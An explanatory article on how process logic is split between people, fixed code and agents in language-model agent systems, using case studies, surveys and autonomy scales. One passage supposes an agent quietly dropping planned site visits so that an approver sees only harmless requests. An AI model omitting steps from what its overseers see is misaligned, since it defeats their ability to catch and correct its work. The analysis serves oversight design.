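# Human-managed and autonomous workflow control in language-model agent systems

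## What an agent pipeline is and what its process logic decides

A language-model agent system is software in which one or more large language models do a piece of work by using tools, for example to search files, run programs, query databases and write documents. Process logic is the set of decisions, for the work as a whole, about the order of the steps, who does them, what standard the results must meet and when to stop. A person can make these decisions during the run, a programmer can write them into code beforehand, or one of the agents can make them as results come in.

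### Agents, pipelines and orchestrators

A language model on its own takes text in and gives text out. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model reads a request and either answers it or names a tool and its input values in a set format. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle for LangChain, a widely used framework for building such programs. The engineering paper *DUCTILE* (2026) adopts the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

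An agent that has to find out why a program crashes might run the program, read the error message, open the file that the message mentions, change a line and run the program again. Nobody wrote that sequence down in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides this loop into planning, acting and observing. It does not count a system without the loop as an agent, however good the system's model is. The study uses "planning" to mean that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, which implies nothing about understanding or intent.

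An agent pipeline is a system in which several agents carry out different steps of a task and pass their results along. Yu and colleagues list the usual roles, including a planner that splits up the task and assigns the parts, an executor that carries out a part, and a reviewer that evaluates the results. The same model can serve as all three agents if it runs separately for each one, with separate instructions and working text.

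The orchestrator is whatever starts the steps, passes results along and determines what comes next. It can be an ordinary program with no language model, another agent, or a person who copies the output of one chat window into the next.

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. In some customer-facing systems, a router agent passed a query to a specialist agent, usually in a single hand-off that included the whole original request, and often only one agent was active at a time. Coding tools were the exception, because in them an orchestrating agent starts worker agents that handle subtasks in parallel. These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms, so they are better evidence of which kinds of system are in use than of how many there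 are.

### The decisions that make up process logic

Suppose a town's engineering office wants a report on the condition of its forty bridges, and agents will do most of the work. Six kinds of decisions determine how the job is done.

- Splitting the goal: the report could have one chapter per district, one per type of defect, or forty short entries.
- Ordering the steps: inspection records and traffic counts can come in at the same time, but the summary has to wait for the chapters.
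- Branching: if a bridge's last inspection is more than two years old, the office needs a new one before anyone drafts the entry.
- Assigning workers: a cheap model can copy figures into tables, while the site visits need a person.
- Accepting or rejecting results: a chapter whose figures disagree with the inspection records goes back for correction.
- Stopping: the work ends when every chapter has passed review, or when the money for model calls runs out.

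A run also involves many smaller choices, such as which search terms to try or how to word a sentence. These stay inside a single step and are not process logic. The distinction matters because an agent can have complete freedom within its step but no control over the process. For example, the agent that drafts the chapter on the river bridges may consult its sources in any order but cannot skip the review.

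Microsoft, in the documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building these systems, reduces the design problem to one question: "who should decide what happens next?" The documentation then asks it separately for several decisions, including which subtask comes next, whether to bring in another agent, when to consult a human and how to recover from a partial failure. For each, the answer can be the model or the developer, and according to Microsoft most systems in production combine the two. The town's office could do the same. It might fix the chapters and their order in code, let an agent choose which bridges need a new inspection, and leave the final acceptance to the chief engineer. Asking whether people or agents control that workflow would get no useful answer until one asked it decision by decision. (Control in this sense is also separate from oversight, which is a person's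 ability to see what a system is doing and to correct or stop it in time.)

### Task graphs and the older workflow managers

People usually write down the ordering decisions as a task graph, a plan in which arrows between tasks show which must finish before which. HTCondor's *DAGMan Introduction*, the manual for a tool that runs jobs on clusters of computers, starts with a diamond-shaped graph of four tasks. Tasks B and C can start once task A has finished, in either order or together, and D has to wait for both. In the bridge report, A might be the list of bridges, B the inspection records, C the traffic counts and D the draft. The graph takes six lines of text, one for each task and two for the arrows.

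*PowerDAG* (2026), which presents an agent system for analysing electricity distribution grids, formally defines a workflow as a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of tool calls and E is a set of ordered pairs of those calls. If the pair (v₁, v₂) is in E, v₁ must finish before v₂ starts. The graph must be a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which means that no call may depend on itself, either directly or through other calls. This guarantees at least one order in which all the calls can run.

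An acyclic task graph needs a separate node for each use of the same tool. A plain task graph therefore cannot represent "Revise the chapter until the reviewer accepts it", because nobody knows beforehand how many nodes to draw.

Scientists were using such graphs long before language models existed. Suter, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *A Terminology for Scientific Workflow Systems*, trace the idea of a workflow back to Ford's assembly line and the term "scientific workflow" to 1996, and they put the number of workflow managers at over 300. A workflow manager is a program that runs a graph by finding machines for the tasks, moving the data and retrying what fails. The scientist supplies the graph. In HTCondor, for example, the user describes it in a file "defined prior to submission". *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) judges that running a workflow is largely a solved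 problem, while specifying one remains manual or semi-automated. These managers therefore automated the execution and left most of the process logic with people.

Workflow managers of the classic design need the whole graph before the run starts, but some managers are more flexible. Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*, call this need the older managers' foundational constraint. Suter and colleagues classified 23 managers in active development and found that 14 support conditional branches. Three of those (AiiDA, Cylc and Galaxy) also support intervention during the run. The manager returns control to the user or to an outside decision program, either of which may repeat tasks, cut off a path, open a new one or end the run. Snakemake, a manager popular in biology, normally has to know the names of its target files before launch,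 but a feature called checkpoints, mentioned in GRAPEVNE's *Data dependent rules*, lets it work out the graph again once some data exist. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, notes that researchers were studying ways to steer and modify running workflows well before AI became common in them.

Still, the figure of 14 out of 23 is less of an exception than it looks, because a conditional branch is a rule that the workflow's author wrote in advance for a situation they foresaw. The manager chooses between two existing paths. Only intervention during the run can add a new path, and that decision comes from outside the manager.

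### The state machine and the rule δ

Loops, rejections and waiting are awkward to draw in a task graph and easy to express in a state machine, a standard device of computer science. A state machine is in exactly one state at any time and moves to another when an input arrives. Shin and colleagues use it to describe traditional workflows and AI agents in the same terms. They write it as

M = (S, Σ, δ, s₀, F)

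and each of the five symbols has a plain meaning in the bridge report.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bridge report |
|---|---|---|
| S | the stages the work can be in | collecting, drafting, reviewing, awaiting approval, done, abandoned |
| Σ (sigma) | the inputs that can arrive | "records complete", "draft finished", "chapter rejected", "chapter accepted", "engineer approves", "budget spent" |
| δ (delta) | the rule that takes the current stage and an input and gives the next stage | reviewing + "chapter rejected" → drafting |
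| s₀ | the stage where the work starts | collecting |
| F | the stages where the work may end | done, abandoned |

The revision loop that did not fit into the task graph takes two entries in δ. One moves the work from drafting to reviewing when a draft is finished, and the other moves it back when the draft is rejected, as many times as necessary. Agent software often uses such stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists planning, executing, waiting for a human and done as typical stages, and recommends writing them out because explicit stages are easier to reason about and test than logic buried inside a loop.

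Shin and colleagues translate a task graph into a state machine by turning each task into a state and each arrow into a transition that fires when a task finishes. This works for tasks in a single line. In the diamond, B and C can run at the same time, but the machine can be in only one state, so each state has to record which tasks are finished. The diamond has six such states: none, A, A and B, A and C, A with B and C, and all four. If forty bridge entries can finish in any order, there are 2⁴⁰ states, roughly a trillion. No one writes out a machine of that size, so for large parallel jobs the state machine is a way to think about control, and the task graph remains the practical notation.

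The notation is useful because it puts most of the process logic in δ. Order, branching, and the consequences of accepting or rejecting a result are all entries in δ, and stopping is a move into F. Splitting the goal and assigning workers also affect S, since a new step means a new stage. But a stage has no effect on the work until δ leads to it, so whoever writes δ controls the workflow.

Agent systems differ in who sets δ and who may change it once the run has begun. In the diamond example, whoever wrote the file sets δ, and nothing changes it afterwards. The same can be true of a pipeline of capable agents. If a programmer has written that a rejected chapter returns to drafting, the reviewing agent's verdict is an input, a member of Σ, which affects the path of the run but doesn't change the rule. A human manager may have no written rule and choose the next stage when the moment comes.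 An agent that plans dynamically constructs δ for the task and revises it as results arrive. Shin and colleagues distinguish five levels of transition rule, from one that stays fixed to one that the system can rewrite along with its stages and goals. They observe that a fixed, deterministic δ makes a run reproducible but limits how far it can adapt.

### Where "workflow" and "agent" got their current meanings

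Much of today's vocabulary goes back to December 2024, when Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers. In a blog post about the guide, also titled *Building effective agents*, Willison complained that people used the word "agent" in many different senses while assuming that everyone shared theirs. The guide distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths coordinate the models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. LangChain's *Workflows and Agents* quotes both definitions and credits Anthropic, and Yu and colleagues use the definition of an agent almost word for word.

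In a workflow, δ is the developer's code, while in an agent the model chooses the next move each turn. The distinction is a good one, but it conflicts with an older, broader use of the word "workflow". Suter and colleagues use it for any structured sequence of tasks, including sequences that adapt during the run or involve people. Anthropic uses it only for a fixed workflow, in which the process logic is written before the run and the agents cannot change it.

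Real systems often mix control by the developer with control by the model, as Anthropic's own examples show. The guide lists five workflow patterns. In four of them, the developer sets the structure: a chain of steps, a router, parallel branches, or a loop in which one model evaluates another's output. In the fifth, orchestrator-workers, a central model decides what the subtasks are and delegates them. The code fixes only that the model will divide the task, delegate the parts and merge the results. Developers of agents also commonly keep control of one piece of process logic, a limit on the number of rounds.

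Later products fit the definitions even less well. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a feature released at the end of May 2026 in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. Claude writes a script that coordinates many agents for one particular task, and a separate program then executes the script. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes this feature from its other multi-agent features by "who holds the plan". Here the script contains the plan, while in the others the model decides turn by turn what to start next. The script is a predefined code path while it runs, so the system is a workflow by the 2024 definition. But the 2024 definitions equated a path set before the run with one set by a developer, and here a model wrote the path minutes earlier, for this task alone.

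## Process logic kept by people: a human manager or a fixed workflow

When people keep the process logic, either a human manager sets δ step by step during the run or a developer fixes it beforehand. Both can produce the same sequence of steps when everything goes as expected. They differ in an unforeseen state, one for which the workflow's author wrote no rule.

Suppose the inspection records for one bridge in the town's report describe a structure that the town replaced last year. The developer wrote rules for missing and outdated records, but not for records of a bridge that no longer exists. A fixed workflow might stop with an error, or follow a catch-all rule that sends unusual cases to a person. It might also carry on and add a normal-looking entry on the demolished bridge, because the records are complete and less than two years old and so pass every check in the code.

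A manager can respond with an unplanned step, such as asking the contractor for drawings of the new bridge. But the manager has to know about the problem first, and one who reads only the finished chapters could easily miss the demolished bridge too. Managers are also less consistent than a fixed workflow, which applies the same rule to all forty bridges. A manager's request on Tuesday may conflict with one made on Monday.

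### A manager at the gate: the airfoil system

Kumar and Karniadakis (2025), in *Toward Autonomous Engineering Design*, built a system of three language-model agents and one person, whom they call the Manager. The system designs airfoils (wing cross-sections) from the four-digit family developed by the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor.

Three numbers determine a shape in this family, each a fraction of the chord, which is the straight line from the front edge to the back edge. The maximum camber measures how far the airfoil's midline bows away from the chord. The other two numbers are the position of that maximum along the chord and the maximum thickness. NACA 5412, for example, has a camber of 5% at 40% of the chord and a thickness of 12%. The half-thickness at a point x along the chord is

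y = 5t(0.2969√x − 0.1260x − 0.3516x² + 0.2843x³ − 0.1015x⁴)

where t is the maximum thickness. With t = 0.12, the formula gives a half-thickness of 0.06 at x = 0.3, so the airfoil reaches its full 12% there.

The agents could vary the camber from 1% to 9.5%, its position from 5% to 90% and the thickness from 1% to 40%. The objective was to maximise the ratio of the lift coefficient to the drag coefficient, C_l/C_d. The operating conditions were Mach 0.6 (60% of the speed of sound), a Reynolds number of 5 × 10⁶ (a measure of the air's momentum relative to its stickiness) and an angle of attack of zero (the chord is parallel to the oncoming air).

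Before the design work began, an agent called the Graph Ontologist extracted concepts and their relationships from 50 articles and reports on NACA airfoils to give the other two agents background knowledge. The design work then followed six steps.

1. The manager states the request: a four-digit airfoil with the highest lift-to-drag ratio under these conditions.
2. The Systems Engineer agent turns the request into requirements. Some have numbers, such as a camber of at most 9% and a thickness between 6% and 20%. Others are qualitative, such as a shape that a factory can make by conventional methods.
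3. The Design Engineer agent draws 100 combinations of the three variables, generates the shapes and estimates lift and drag with two simulation tools, AeroSandbox and NeuralFoil. A filter discards designs with a lift coefficient below 0.5 and passes on the ten best.
4. The Systems Engineer agent looks at each shape and its numbers, marks it valid or invalid and suggests improvements. The manager can add comments.
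5. The Design Engineer agent picks one candidate and revises it. Review and revision repeat until the manager accepts a design.
6. An optimisation tool adjusts the outline of the accepted design to improve its lift-to-drag ratio.

The table follows the designs through the run. The last two ratios follow from the coefficients that Kumar and Karniadakis report.

| Design | Camber | C_l | C_d | C_l/C_d | Systems Engineer agent | Manager |
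|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 36 | 9.2% | 1.42 | 0.0043 | 331 | invalid, camber above 9% | no comment reported |
| Sample 22 | 8.0% | 1.244 | 0.0051 | 245 | valid | no comment reported |
| First revision, NACA 9512 | 9% | 1.135 | 0.0055 | 206 | valid | rejects it, wants a camber of 1–6% |
| Second revision, NACA 5412 | 5% | 0.582 | 0.0058 | 101 | valid | rejects it, wants a C_l near 0.7 |
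| Accepted design | above 6% | 0.8077 | 0.0061 | 132 | not reported | accepts it |
| After optimisation | free outline | 0.811 | 0.0044 | 184 | no review | no review |

The Systems Engineer agent passed both revisions, and the manager overruled it both times. If the agent's verdict had been final, the loop would have ended with the first revision and a ratio of 206, which is higher than the finished design's 184. The manager accepted a lower ratio, although the request told the agents to maximise it, to get a more standard camber and a better pitching moment (the tendency of the wing to twist its nose down). The original request mentioned neither. This is a good argument for leaving acceptance to a person, since the manager expressed these preferences only after seeing a design. It doesn't show that the manager's wing is better, because the simulation tools are quick approximations and Kumar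 and Karniadakis report no comparison run in which the agent made the final decision.

The run also shows how a manager's instructions can get lost. After limiting the camber to 6%, the manager asked for more lift, which conflicted with the limit because lift rises with camber. The Systems Engineer agent suggested 6% or 7%, the Design Engineer agent chose 7%, and the manager accepted the design. The Design Engineer seems to have overlooked the limit, since its printed reasoning lists the permitted camber as 0% to 9%, the range in the original requirements, and does not mention the 6% limit. Kumar and Karniadakis interpret the choice differently, saying that the agents recognised the need to exceed the limit to meet competing requirements. A fixed workflow with the limit written in as a check would have rejected the 7% design and exposed the conflict.

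Sorting the decisions by who made them gives a mixed picture:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The six steps, their order and which agent does each | the researchers, in the fixed loop |
| The standard a design must meet | the Systems Engineer agent writes it, the researchers add the minimum lift of 0.5, and the manager can change it at any review |
| Which candidate to revise, and how | the Design Engineer agent |
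| Another round or on to optimisation | the manager |
| The end of the run | the fixed loop, after one optimisation |

The manager therefore controls one gate in an otherwise fixed workflow. Kumar and Karniadakis describe the manager as a "gatekeeper and evaluator" who does not manipulate the agents directly. The agents influence the standard and the shape of the airfoil, but not the sequence of steps.

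One requirement was a critical Mach number above 0.6, which means that the air flowing over the wing should stay below the speed of sound at the operating speed. The Systems Engineer agent called for a check of this in review after review, but none of the workflow's six steps includes one, and the agent had no way to add it. In its reasoning about one sample, the agent noted that it had no direct data on the point.

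Kumar and Karniadakis acknowledge that their demonstration assumes a fairly linear path, while unexpected sub-processes and extra iterations are common in real design work. They also point out that the agents work with a predefined set of tools, and they see the ability to create tools during the run as important for more autonomous design. That ability would have solved only half of the problem with the critical Mach number, because an agent might have written a program to calculate it, but somebody would still have had to decide that the calculation belonged between review and optimisation, which is a decision about process logic. *Engineering.ai* (2025), a comparable project, gives an agent more of this authority by having a Chief Engineer agent rather than a person draw up the plan of simulations.

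These figures come from the revised version of December 2025. In the November version, Kumar and Karniadakis set the speed at Mach 0.8. Optimisation raised the lift coefficient from 0.763 to 1.097, while drag fell from 0.0067 to 0.0059. In both versions, the division of labour was the same and the manager rejected a design that the reviewing agent had passed.

### A fixed workflow that follows the structure of the task

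A designer rarely knows in advance how many revisions a wing will need or which objections will come up. In other work, such as customs classification, the sequence of decisions is already written down. Customs officers use codes from the Harmonized System (HS), the international list of traded goods, to determine the duty on a product. *HSCodeComp* (2025), a benchmark of 632 products from an online marketplace, describes a ten-digit code in which the first two digits give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading, while the last four are specific to a country.

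*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Chinese tariff that goes down these levels in order. The task is hard because several rules compete. A language model that has to name the code in one step typically gets the product's material right but overlooks a rule that gives priority to its form or function.

One example is a self-adhesive plastic film that protects phone screens. The first stage extracts the material, form and function from the seller's description and sets aside marketing terms such as "matte". The second searches the tariff and returns about forty possible headings. The third uses a language model to cut these to about ten based only on their titles. The fourth loads the legal notes for the remaining chapters and reduces the list to three. Under the notes and the general rules, the film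 fits heading 39.19, which names self-adhesive plastic sheets and film, better than 39.26, a residual heading for other plastic articles. The fifth stage finds the subheading, 3919.90. The sixth ranks the final candidates and quotes the notes that support or count against each one.

Zhang and colleagues fixed this sequence because the tariff already sets it, so there is no benefit in having a model work it out again. The model can reconsider its judgement within a stage, for instance by demoting a heading that a chapter note excludes, but it cannot skip a stage, add one or return to the search. No person makes decisions during the run, but people still control all of the process logic because engineers set it beforehand.

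On the benchmark, the system's first choice matched the label for 75.0% of products at four digits and 64.2% at six. Zhang and colleagues traced the 158 errors at four digits. In 102 of them, the fourth stage had kept the right heading but ranked another one above it, and in 35 the search had missed the right heading altogether. This kind of diagnosis is an advantage of fixed stages, because engineers know which part to repair. The drawback is that the run continues with whatever the search returned. In those 35 cases, an agent in charge of its own steps might have noticed that none of the candidates fitted and searched again.

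The accuracy is uncertain because some of the labels look wrong. For one self-adhesive screen film, the benchmark gives 3926.90, the residual subheading, and so counts the system's answer as an error. Zhang and colleagues had a language model and then a customs expert review all 226 disagreements at six digits. They judged that the rules supported the system's answer in 96 cases and the label in 34. Another 83 were borderline, and in 13 the product description or the label was faulty. Counting the 96 and the 13 as correct raises the score to 515 of 632, or 81%. (Zhang and colleagues report 85.8%, which does not follow from their counts.) Reviewing only disagreements can raise the score but not lower it, because it misses cases where the system matched a faulty label.

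These results also do not show that a fixed workflow beats an agent that plans for itself. Published results for such agents on this benchmark are for the full ten-digit code, which is harder to get right, and Zhang and colleagues did not run one on the six-digit task. They do report that a much smaller model in the same workflow gave the same six-digit answer as the larger one for 77% of products, and they take this as a sign that the workflow makes the choice of model less important. That is plausible, but the 77% only measures how often the two models agreed, and they do not report the smaller model's accuracy.

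### What developers do in production

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how developers divide control in systems with real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in production or a pilot.

In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's insurance approval agent always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical necessity and then identifies risks. The agent can choose how to complete each step, but not the order. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, to migrate code between software versions, and it used an isolated environment with automatic tests before anything went live.

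In the survey, 68% of the systems could run at most ten steps before they needed input from a user, and 47% could run at most four. These figures measure how long a system can run without user input, so the 68% is not the share of agents under close human control, although people sometimes cite it that way. It includes agents that choose all ten of their steps, and it might include a chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next one. The 16 out of 20 is better evidence of who holds the process logic, although it comes from far fewer systems.

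Developers set these limits mainly for reliability. Pan and colleagues found that teams call reliability their biggest problem but can still run agents in production because they restrict what the agents can do until the remaining errors are tolerable. For example, an agent that investigates outages can read the systems and write a report, but leaves any change to an engineer. Teams said they also limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable, and answers had to be timely. Many had turned an existing business process into a workflow and kept its steps in the same order.

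Much of this stems from the difficulty of checking the work. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with known answers. The insurance agent's mistakes are discovered only long after the run, through financial losses or delays for patients. Compilers and tests can check code within minutes, which probably helps explain why the one team with free-roaming agents was working on code. If this is right, how much control developers keep depends at least as much on how quickly they can detect an error as on how well the agent plans.

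The developers reported these reasons themselves, and the study did not compare the same system with and without a fixed sequence. Pan and colleagues also found that systems could take more steps in a wider sample that included research projects and prototypes. They interpret this as a sign that teams tighten control as they approach deployment. The interviews are consistent with that interpretation, but the survey compared different systems at one time and did not follow any from prototype to product.

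The sample also has limits. Pan and colleagues started from their professional networks and recruited at events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps, so even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

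The data are also a year old, and the field changes quickly. Surveys from 2026 cover permissions and approval instead of steps, so they are only indirect updates. According to Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), 89% of teams that use agents now let them write data, compared with 52% a year earlier. Notion (2026), which published results from the same survey, divides the teams into 10% whose agents can only read, 65% whose agents can write with a human in the loop and 25% that grant full autonomy. A survey by the software company Nylas, reported in PPC Land's *Agentic AI is already in production*, found much less autonomy, with only 4% of teams letting agents act without any human approval and 38% approving every action. The difference between 25% and 4% suggests that such answers depend heavily on the question and on who responds. In a third survey, which Stack Overflow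 ran in late April 2026 and TraeAI reposted, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The surveys suggest that agents have gained permissions quickly while most teams still want a person involved somewhere. None of them shows whether that person directs the workflow or only approves individual actions.

The change is easier to see in coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to its figures for Anthropic's own staff, reprinted in The Greek Courier, people intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These employees were using their own company's product, so other workplaces may lag well behind.

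### What it costs to keep people in charge

The most obvious drawback of a human manager is delay. If an agent needs five minutes for a revision and the manager takes an hour to look at it, three rounds take more than three hours, and the agent works for only fifteen minutes of that. A faster agent would hardly help, because nearly all of the time is spent waiting for the manager. The delay is a serious problem when hundreds of runs are waiting for the same engineer, but it matters less if the alternative is a person doing the whole job over several days.

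Asking people more often can also make their decisions worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which users who have to approve every command stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over this task by default for most of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points. The airfoil system already works roughly this way, since the manager saw a few finished candidates rather than the hundred samples or the individual simulations.

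A fixed workflow avoids most of the waiting, but it is brittle. Its rules cover only the situations its author foresaw, and they depend on components that change. One team told Pan and colleagues that new language models could break its agent workflows because it had tuned the instructions and tests to a particular model's behaviour. The team had to keep running old models alongside new ones. A better model can therefore make a fixed workflow perform worse until a developer adjusts it.

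The work a change requires depends on which part of the system it affects. China revises its tariff about once a year, and Zhang and colleagues then update the index for the affected chapters without changing the six stages. Improvements to the stages have come in new releases, and the published results are from the seventh. Engineers adapt the workflow between runs in response to what goes wrong.

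A new kind of task requires a new design. Kumar and Karniadakis plan to take the airfoil beyond its first outline by adding an agent that runs more detailed flow simulations, and they will have to decide where it fits into the loop. Zhang and colleagues expect their approach to carry over to export controls and drug schedules, which also consist of written rules in a hierarchy, but someone would have to break the new rules down into notes, exclusions and priorities before the system could process any cases.

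Whether a fixed workflow is worth building depends mainly on how often it will be used. Customs administrations process more than a billion declarations a year, so months of engineering add very little to the cost of each. For an analysis that an engineering team will do only once, writing the workflow may take longer than doing the analysis.

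## Controlling the workflow and overseeing it are different things

Control of a workflow is about who decides what happens next, while oversight is about who can see, judge and stop the work in time. People define all of the process logic in a fixed workflow, but there may be nobody monitoring it once it is running. An agent that writes its own plan may have an engineer watching every step. People call both systems "autonomous", which confuses control with oversight.

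The town's bridge report can combine control and oversight in four ways:

| | Someone can see, judge and stop the work | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| People hold the process logic | Code fixes the chapters and their order, and the chief engineer reads each chapter before it goes out. | The same code runs every night and posts the report on the town's website, and no one at the office checks it. |
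| An agent holds the process logic | An agent chooses which bridges to look into and changes its plan as records arrive. An engineer follows the work, can halt it, and has to agree before anything goes out. | The same agent plans, revises and posts the report, and the office learns of mistakes from residents. |

An entry on the demolished bridge could reach the public from either right-hand cell, whether a programmer or an agent chose the steps.

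### Cases that are hard to place

The nightly script belongs in the upper right cell even if it keeps a log that anyone at the office could open, because oversight has to happen before residents rely on the report. If nobody is due to read the log by then, it can help only with a later inquiry. The script runs unattended even though it cannot plan.

An agent that rewrites its plan but asks before every action belongs in the lower left cell, though less securely than it seems. The engineer can block any path by refusing an action, but refusing doesn't choose another path. The requests also cover only what the agent intends to do. If it drops the site visits for ten bridges from its plan, the engineer sees only harmless requests, such as to open a file or draft an entry, and none about the visits. To catch the omission, the engineer has to see the plan as well as the actions.

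A person who approves every request without reading it delays the work without exercising any judgement. A system that relies on such approvals belongs in the right-hand column, even though its records show a human decision at every step.

The manager who sets the goal and sees only the final report is harder to classify. This manager decides what the work is for and whether to accept it, and the agent decides everything in between. If the agent only reads files and writes a draft, the manager can discard the draft with little loss. If the agent has also closed a bridge to lorries, the report comes too late for the manager to prevent the closure. Even when the agent only writes a draft, the manager could overlook an error like the entry on the demolished bridge.

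### Where the approval points lie

In the state machine for the bridge report, "awaiting approval" is a stage that the work leaves only when a person responds. An approval point is any stage of this kind. Three common terms differ in where these points lie:

- Human-in-the-loop: the run has at least one approval point, and the work waits there. If only some paths lead through it, a person is in the loop only for the cases that take those paths.
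- Human-on-the-loop: the run has no approval points, but a person watches it and can step in at any stage. In the notation of the state machine, δ has an entry for "person says stop" at every stage.
- End-to-end operation: no human decision falls between the stated goal and the finished result.

When the person overseeing an agent is away, a system with a human in the loop stops at the next approval point, while one with a human on the loop keeps working unwatched. Neither term specifies who controls the workflow, because an approval point can be part of either a fixed sequence or a plan that an agent wrote.

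End-to-end operation describes what happened in a run, while the other two terms describe how the run was set up. If an engineer watches closely and never needs to step in, the run is both end-to-end and overseen. Some labels make this combination easy to miss. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, defines four levels of autonomy largely by whether the application needs human confirmation. It calls the highest level "human-out-of-the-loop", even though someone can still be watching a system that needs no confirmation.

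### What the autonomy scales measure

Scales of autonomy are much older than language-model agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for operating undersea equipment remotely. At the bottom of that scale, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves, or if the human does not veto it in time. Near the top, it acts first, and the levels differ in whether the human is told. A single number on this scale therefore mixes control over decisions, which mostly distinguishes the lower levels, with oversight, which mostly distinguishes the upper ones.

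Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale by separating four functions that a machine can take over, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. In the bridge report, an agent might gather and analyse the records almost alone while the chief engineer chooses which bridges to inspect. The model mainly measures how work and decisions are divided, and it includes oversight through the approval and veto levels. It can describe a single step as well as a whole workflow, so a machine can have a high level of automated decision-making without holding the process logic.

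Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the user.

| User's role | Who plans | What the user can do during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | the user | direct the work and call on the agent for help |
| Collaborator | both | edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | the agent, with the user's feedback | pause the agent and ask for changes |
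| Approver | the agent | supply passwords, resolve blockages and approve consequential actions |
| Observer | the agent | read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The agent does more of the planning at each level down the table, and the user has less power to intervene. The scale therefore combines control and oversight into one measure, which works only if they change together. Feng and colleagues describe a capable agent that has to consult its user before each action as having low autonomy. But if that agent also does all the planning, its user fits the role of approver, the second-highest level. The nightly script runs without any user involvement, which is how they define high autonomy, but it does none of the planning they expect of an agent at the top level.

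Their main argument doesn't depend on the exact levels. They treat autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's capability, so a strong agent can work under close supervision and a weak one can run alone on a simple task. They also ask how designers can keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests, which implies that assigning someone the approver role does not guarantee oversight.

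Research on business processes offers the clearest measure of workflow control. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) distinguishes between who carries out each activity and who orchestrates the whole process. A human, a rule-based system or an agent can fill either role. In one of the paper's examples, a detective runs an investigation, a program searches criminal records and an agent analyses digital evidence. The detective remains the orchestrator however many activities are delegated. A human orchestrator corresponds to a human manager, a rule-based orchestrator to a fixed workflow, and an agent orchestrator to dynamic planning.

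This scheme has no separate axis for oversight, which makes its definitions unclear. Dumas and colleagues describe an autonomous system as one in which agents manage the process without human supervision, but add that humans may act as supervisors who intervene to prevent undesired consequences. These statements are compatible only if the first is about control and the second is about oversight.

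### How people oversee agents in practice

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

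Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. In the terms above, they move from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but the figures can't show whether total oversight rose or fell. Users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer redirect the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions would probably become more common even if people paid less attention. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to go on alone.

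The agent also creates approval points itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, which let the user decide how that part of the work would proceed.

Anthropic's data on customers who build their own agents are less certain. A person appeared to be in the loop for 73% of tool calls overall, 87% of those for the simplest tasks and 67% of those for the most complex. Claude classified each tool call in isolation, so the figures don't include any review that happens later in the customer's own system. If the pattern is real, people are less involved in the tasks where an error may be harder to spot.

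According to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to perform an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether. The high approval rate for actions doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. But the difference between the two rates suggests that people are readier to use an approval point when they can steer the work than when they have to judge one command among hundreds.

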